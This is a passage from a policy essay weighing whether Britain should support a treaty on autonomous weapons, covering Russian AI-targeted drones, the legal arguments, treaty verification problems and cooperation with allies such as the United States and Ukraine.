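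The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this and other drones believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the drone had no link to an operator and was looking for propane tanks.

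So Russia is probably not waiting for a treaty. But a crash and a single test are weak evidence that autonomous targeting brings a large advantage. The Zaporizhzhia attack also shows what a two-tier treaty would add. The Red Cross's rules would bar anyone from sending an autonomous weapon to find a petrol station, because a petrol station can become a military objective only through its use.

Kaushal predicted in 2022 that autonomous systems would mostly support traditional weapons for the next ten years, as drones then did by spotting for artillery. Drones in general have advanced faster than that. Ukraine built about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, according to Urbanski. It is much less clear that autonomous targeting has advanced faster than Kaushal predicted.

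### Is existing law enough?

Major Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army officer, made the best-known British think-tank case against a ban in 2018, as a visiting fellow at Chatham House. Her article, which the World Economic Forum republished as World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer*, runs as follows:

1. People can lose control of force in quite different ways. An army might misuse a simple heat-triggered machine gun, or a system might give its operators too much information and too little time. Talks that lump these problems together will not solve them.
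2. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Only a moral agent can make that judgement, and a machine is not one.
3. So the law already effectively prohibits leaving such decisions to an unpredictable machine. No sensible commander would want to do so anyway.
4. Well-designed automated systems under effective human control can help armed forces obey the law, which is part of the reason not to prohibit them.
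5. States should therefore apply the law they have, and use the Geneva talks to share good practice.

This is a reasonable case against a full ban, but a two-tier treaty would still allow the well-controlled systems that McKendrick wants to protect. If the law already forbids poorly controlled ones, Britain would lose nothing by signing a treaty that forbids them too. She could reply that a loosely drafted treaty might also ban useful weapons, as ministers feared in 2024, but that would be a reason for Britain to help draft it.

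Existing law is also probably less clear than McKendrick suggests. Dear agreed with her in 2023 that it was sufficient, but he read it almost the opposite way. He told the Lords that testers could check whether a machine met the principles of distinction and proportionality, and that commanders could delegate to it if it did. Black also thought the legal structures were in place. Payne was less sure. He said humanitarian law fudges a conflict between every person's right to life and weighing numbers of deaths, and saw no straightforward way to code that into a machine.

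McKendrick and Dear, both experienced military professionals, disagreed about whether the law lets a machine judge proportionality at all. The position that existing law suffices leaves British commanders without an answer, which a treaty could provide.

The Red Cross agrees with McKendrick that unpredictable autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but wants states to prohibit them expressly, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes. In October 2023 the Red Cross's president and the UN secretary-general jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives a practical reason for new rules, which is that it could be very hard to hold anyone responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistake. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, and prosecutors must usually prove that a suspect intended the crime, but if a commander sends an autonomous drone into a jammed area, nobody may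 see what it attacks.

Shortly after Labour took office in 2024, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 criticised ministers in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* for having described a possible treaty as a threat to UK defence interests. She thinks the greater danger is a race to the bottom without specific rules, in which civilians would suffer and developers would lack clear guidance. She wants willing states to negotiate first, in the hope that their standards will influence the rest. That may happen, but she gives no example of a treaty that has changed the behaviour of a power like Russia, and the military-advantage argument is mainly about such powers.

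### What Britain would give up

The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably disadvantage Britain most on a front line with heavy radio jamming. Suppose an enemy's drones could hunt British soldiers without a radio link, while British drones needed a pilot to pick each human target. The ban would still let a British drone finish an attack after losing contact if its pilot had already chosen the target, but the drone could not go on to look for other soldiers. Supporters of a treaty should admit that this disadvantage could lead to British deaths.

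Black argued in 2023 that Britain does not have to copy every weapon it considers unethical. If it decided against using swarms, for example, he said it would have to invest heavily in ways to defeat them. He compared this with space, where he said Britain had placed a moratorium on one kind of destructive anti-satellite missile while investing in other capabilities.

Such defences can be very expensive, though. Urbanski reports that in the Iran war, drones costing a few thousand dollars each forced defenders to fire interceptors costing millions, and that the United States used about half its stock of Patriot missiles. Britain would need cheaper defences, and some of the best may be autonomous guns like those in the example of the 40 drones.

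Having no treaty carries military risks too. Payne described an American RAND war game in which teams of people and machines faced each other. Neither side knew how much the other had delegated to its machines, so the players struck early and the conflict escalated quickly. Kaushal similarly worried that AI and cheap sensors might let each side find the other's forces and tempt both to attack first. Limits on autonomy could reduce that danger for Britain, but only if Britain could check that its rivals were keeping to them.

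## Could a treaty be verified, and would it divide Britain from its allies?

People who doubt that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be verified often mix up three problems. Drafters have to define the weapons it restricts, and members have to detect breaches and respond to them. Better inspection helps only with detecting breaches.

### Definition, detection and response

States still disagree about how to define a lethal autonomous weapon. Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe the Geneva session of March 2026, which their Singapore research institute attended. Delegations were moving towards counting target identification among the functions that make a weapon autonomous, but they could not agree on the wording. They also disagreed about whether the weapon had to be lethal, and some wanted "lethal" to cover only effects on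 people. Under that wording, a machine that targeted empty vehicles might fall outside the treaty, however thorough the inspections were.

In 2024 the UK government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons, a term it used for systems that lack "context-appropriate human involvement" or for which no person is responsible. The Royal Navy has the automated Phalanx gun, though its crews decide when to switch it on. Even with access to every British warship, an inspector could not determine whether the government's statement was true without an agreed standard for how much human involvement is enough.

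Even when a breach is detected, states must still decide how to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, which confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian officials, and the inspectorate confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. One of the most intrusive inspection systems in arms control did not stop Russia from cheating, but it helped Britain prove its case. Britain has stayed in the convention. The CCW, the forum for the current talks on autonomous weapons, has no inspectorate.

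### Two identical aircraft

The case against a treaty on grounds of verification has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A treaty protects Britain only if Britain can tell whether its rivals are obeying it.
2. Whether a weapon breaks the rules depends on how its software and crew choose targets, which nobody can see from outside.
3. No state will give foreign inspectors enough access to check this, and it could change the software after they left.
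4. So a rival could cheat in secret while Britain kept its word.
5. Britain should therefore not join.

Two combat drones could have the same sensors, computer, radio and missiles, and both could search for targets by themselves, as BAE's Taranis was designed to do. The only difference might be that one drone's software will not release a missile until a commander has approved the target, while someone has switched that requirement off in the other.

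The two drones look the same on a runway, in a satellite photograph and in flight. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the German armed forces' university in Munich, wrote in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that nobody can tell how far a weapon depends on human input "by merely inspecting it from the outside". Members of Cold War treaties, by contrast, agreed on definitions of missiles and tanks and then counted them.

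A weapon that needs human approval to fire may not always need it. Peace News' *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'* points out that a technical upgrade can remove the requirement. Phalanx doesn't need an upgrade. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in March 2023 that such guns can run either in a mode where a person authorises each use of force or in a fully autonomous one.

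### What an inspector could learn

An inspector can sometimes show from a weapon's hardware that it is autonomous, but can hardly ever rule this out. If a drone searches for its own targets and has no radio, no operator can approve them, so it must be autonomous. Ukrainian investigators relied on wreckage when they concluded that Russia was letting AI choose final targets. But finding a radio shows only that an operator could approve targets, not that anyone does.

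Inspectors would learn much more from the code. They could find the approval step in the program and calculate a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. They could then compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a few random drones. That would catch the second drone on the day of the visit, but the owner could load another version the next morning. The code might also show an enemy how the drone recognises its targets and so how to fool it, which gives any armed force, including Britain's, good reason to refuse access.

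The relevant code may not be on the aircraft. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told a meeting reported by UNA-UK that decision-making is sometimes spread across systems, from onboard software to data processing in the cloud. Testing the weapon instead of reading its code also has problems. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told the Lords that the same test may give different results on different runs, and that no method had been clearly proven for testing such adaptable systems.

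Records of attacks could show who approved each target, when, and how long they looked at the image. This is the best evidence of whether approval was a formality, since an officer who approved a strike every two seconds cannot have checked much. To guard against forgery, the drone could create a digital fingerprint of each record as it was made, and the state could lodge the fingerprints, but not the records, with a treaty body. If another member alleged a breach, the state could hand over the matching records. But a guilty government could leave attacks out or refuse to cooperate in wartime, so the scheme would be better at helping an innocent state clear its name than at catching a guilty one.

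Weapons reviews are the least useful of the four at present, because outsiders seldom see them. Boulanin said the law does not require states to disclose the results and that most do not. He could not point to any recent review of an autonomous weapon. A published review would show what limits a state's lawyers thought necessary, but not whether its forces kept to them.

The third premise is therefore largely right about a rule that a person must approve each target, but it is weaker for some other rules. Violations of the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave more evidence, since investigators could examine who was hit and, if they recovered the drone, what its software had been looking for. A single strike might still be an error or a human pilot's choice, but a pattern of strikes would be harder to explain that way. Drafters could give priority to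 rules whose violations would leave this kind of evidence.

### Who makes the argument in Britain

British defence figures have mostly made only parts of this argument. In 2024 ministers predicted that adversaries would ignore the rules, which is as much a problem of responding to violations as of detecting them. Lord Sedwill came closer to addressing verification when he doubted that an international regulator could be effective.

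Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former chief of the defence staff who sat on the Lords committee, wanted to avoid new law for a different reason. He told witnesses in March 2023 that the difficulty was complying with existing law while getting the full benefit of AI. He saw three ways to do this: selective bans, technical limits on the autonomy of deployed weapons, and tighter battlefield rules. Britain could adopt all three without verifying what other countries do.

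In *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, a RUSI Journal article, Dear and Pacholska reject new rules more completely. They argue that existing humanitarian law covers people who delegate lethal force to machines, and they consider the international talks on autonomous weapons unnecessary. If they are right, even a perfectly verifiable treaty would be pointless. Their case depends on the law being clear enough, and Dear's disagreement with McKendrick over proportionality gives reason to doubt that it is.

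### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters of a treaty can reply that several weapons bans operate with little inspection. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system. Members of the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions report annually on their stockpiles and can ask one another to explain suspicious conduct. The landmine treaty also lets members send a fact-finding mission. Outside monitors, many of them campaigners, do much of the remaining checking by collecting evidence from minefields and hospitals.

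This is a fair answer to the first premise. Britain joined all three agreements even though it could not search Russian or Chinese depots, and neither Russia nor China joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. It accepted limits on its own forces because it thought the weapons did too much harm for their military value and hoped others would come to avoid them.

Opponents reasonably reply that autonomous weapons are harder to recognise and matter more militarily. A deminer can identify a landmine by looking at it, whereas the crater left by an autonomous drone may be no different from one left by a piloted drone. Sauer, who wants binding regulation, agrees that the military stakes are higher. He describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche, and landmines and cluster munitions as weapons that armed forces could at least partly replace. He thinks armed forces see autonomy as far more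 valuable.

Recent events in Europe support his view of the military stakes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention. Their governments had concluded that they needed every available means of stopping a Russian invasion.

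Verification had little to do with the decision of five states to leave the landmine treaty. Russia had never joined, so it could not have secretly breached the treaty, and the five left openly after giving the required six months' notice. Their departure is evidence that states may abandon a ban when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. For a treaty on autonomous weapons, that is a much more serious problem than the occasional hidden violation.

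It also shows that joining need not be permanent, and Britain could insist on a similar withdrawal clause. Rearming after withdrawal would be quicker than with landmines, which a country must buy or make again, because the drones would already exist and might need only new software. But Britain's rivals could rearm just as quickly, and they could prepare in secret and switch the software over on the first day of a war.

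### Would it obstruct work with the United States?

Another objection is that a treaty could divide Britain from the United States, even if inspection were perfect. Britain plans to fight alongside the United States and relies heavily on American technology. If Britain accepted binding rules and the United States did not, British forces might be unable to use some shared weapons or take part in some joint attacks. The United States might also share less with Britain if British lawyers could block such operations.

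The question of whether a treaty would divide Britain from its allies became more pressing on 22 September 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's digital and AI office on "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The announcement also reported that in British waters the previous week, a British-made undersea drone called Excalibur had fired a heavyweight torpedo developed by the United States and Australia, an example of how closely British and American weapons already fit together.

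*'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly, hours before Burnham addressed it, that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Trump was talking about AI in general, but the United States had long resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in particular. Britain is seeking closer ties regardless. Streeting went to Washington in October to call for a renewed partnership built on innovation and industrial scale, according to *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026).

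The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a useful test, because Britain joined it and the United States did not. Britain and other American allies wanted to protect joint operations, so Article 21 lets a member's forces cooperate with a non-member that might use cluster munitions. The member still may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly ask for their use when it alone chooses the munition. It must also try to discourage non-members from using them.

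The arrangement has worked fairly well. The United States removed the cluster munitions it had kept on British territory, and the two countries kept fighting together in Afghanistan and against Islamic State. When the United States decided in July 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Britain had signed a convention that discouraged their use, but the decision caused no lasting rift.

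A clause on cooperation with allies, like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A cluster bomb is a separate weapon, so a British officer can ask an ally to use a different one, but autonomy may be a setting in software that both countries use. Suppose a British radar detects a column of vehicles and passes the data to an American drone, which picks its own targets. The clause could permit the exchange of data, but the drafters would have to decide whether a British officer who chose the search area had cooperated with an ally or had used the drone. If British engineers had written part of the drone's targeting software, the drafters would also have to decide whether Britain had helped develop a banned weapon.

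These drafting problems are real but probably solvable. The treaty could place the duty on the state whose commander activates the weapon and sets its limits. The new partnership could build shared systems with a national setting that requires British crews, but not American ones, to approve targets. NATO members already send forces on joint missions under different national restrictions. Adding the setting would take time and money, and British units might be slower than American ones in the same battle.

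### The allies who disagree with Washington

Britain has other allies besides the United States. Minor noted in 2024 that Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands supported a binding instrument, as did New Zealand, which belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence group with Britain. In 2025, fourteen NATO members backed negotiations on the Geneva text. If those countries join a treaty and Britain does not, Britain could have a milder version of the same problem with them.

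Britain already has a similar legal difference with an ally over landmines. British troops lead NATO's battlegroup in Estonia, and Estonia may now lay mines that Britain may not. The landmine treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which allows members to join military operations with non-members. But when Britain ratified the landmine treaty in 1998, it declared that merely taking part in operations with non-members would not count as assisting them. So allies can work together under different rules if their lawyers prepare for it.

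Ukraine may be a more awkward partner than either group. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, whose battlefield data it can use to train military AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) promises jointly developed models, "joint assurance" of the results and interoperability with NATO, but creates no legal obligations. Ukraine is fighting for survival and has reportedly tested fully autonomous drones, so it might well want a jointly developed system to do things that a treaty would forbid Britain to do. But joint assurance would give British and Ukrainian engineers more practice in checking each other's military AI than most treaty members could expect.

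### Depending less on America

Some British commentators question whether Britain must depend on the United States. Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary-general, presented a Lords report at a Chatham House event in April 2026 and said that Britain's high level of military dependence on America was "no longer tenable". Phil Tinline (2026) addresses the fear that Washington could limit or disable technology British forces rely on in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published in the institute's magazine, The World Today. He argues that Britain can develop its own AI and other advanced systems without giving up the alliance.

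Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, uses similar language in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026), where he calls the deal with Ukraine "AI sovereignty in practice".

Tinline's proposal is about who controls Britain's technology, so it neither replaces a treaty nor requires one. If Britain followed his advice, it would be freer to accept rules that Washington rejected and to build autonomous weapons that Washington would not sell it. Britain will still depend on the United States for at least the next few years, so the objection that a treaty could divide it from its allies will still apply.

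### National rules, with or without a treaty

In *It is Time for the UK to Regulate AI Use*, a 2023 article for RUSI's Newsbrief, Mikolaj Firlej urged the British government to follow the American lead and build a framework that allies could share. He was referring to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated that January, which requires a detailed review before the armed forces field such a weapon.

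A shared framework among allies for reviewing weapons would address interoperability, since British and American weapons would pass similar checks. A government that wanted to avoid a treaty could offer the framework instead, but it would be a poor substitute because it would put no duties on Russia or China. It would also depend on American policy, and a later administration could rewrite a Pentagon directive. The framework looks more useful alongside a treaty. Britain would need national rules to carry out its treaty obligations anyway, and allies that had already agreed how to review weapons would find it easier to trust one another's results.

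Yasmin Afina, then a research associate at Chatham House, put more weight on what happens after a weapon enters service. She told the Lords in March 2023 that legal reviews are useful but that a system that passes one may stop complying as it changes. She therefore wanted constant monitoring and auditing, and mentioned that Chatham House was exploring American drug regulation as a model, under which products are released in stages, monitored for side effects and withdrawn if things go wrong. She acknowledged that military and commercial secrecy would make independent audits difficult, but did not want developers to "mark their own homework".

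Later in the session, Afina said that existing law covered even futuristic weapons but needed a lot of clarification, which could come through "a treaty or soft law" (non-binding standards). She warned that a treaty would be incredibly difficult to negotiate in the current political climate, and preferred to consider binding and non-binding measures together. Her audits could accompany a treaty or start without one, and would produce records that a treaty body might ask to see.

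Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson responded directly to the Ukrainian and American partnerships in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), an article for the American defence website War on the Rocks. Wilkinson is a research fellow in Chatham House's Digital Society Programme. She and Cole expect Britain's reliance on the United States to continue and to create new risks. They call for safeguards such as mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI, and want Britain to help shape international governance. They warn that without these steps, rapid investment in military AI may undermine the security it is meant to provide.

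Mandatory tests at home would reveal nothing about Russian drones, so they cannot replace a treaty's limits on rivals, but they could make Britain's own promises easier to believe. If ministers published summaries of their weapons reviews, for example, they could ask other governments to do the same. Allies would also see, before a joint operation began, how British rules on human approval differed from their own.

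In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI argues that governments too often treat the choice as a binding treaty or nothing. Some policymakers, he notes, see political declarations and guidance on existing law as steps that could lead to binding rules, while others fear that modest measures will take the place of stronger ones. British ministers could present national testing as preparation for a treaty or as a reason Britain does not need one.
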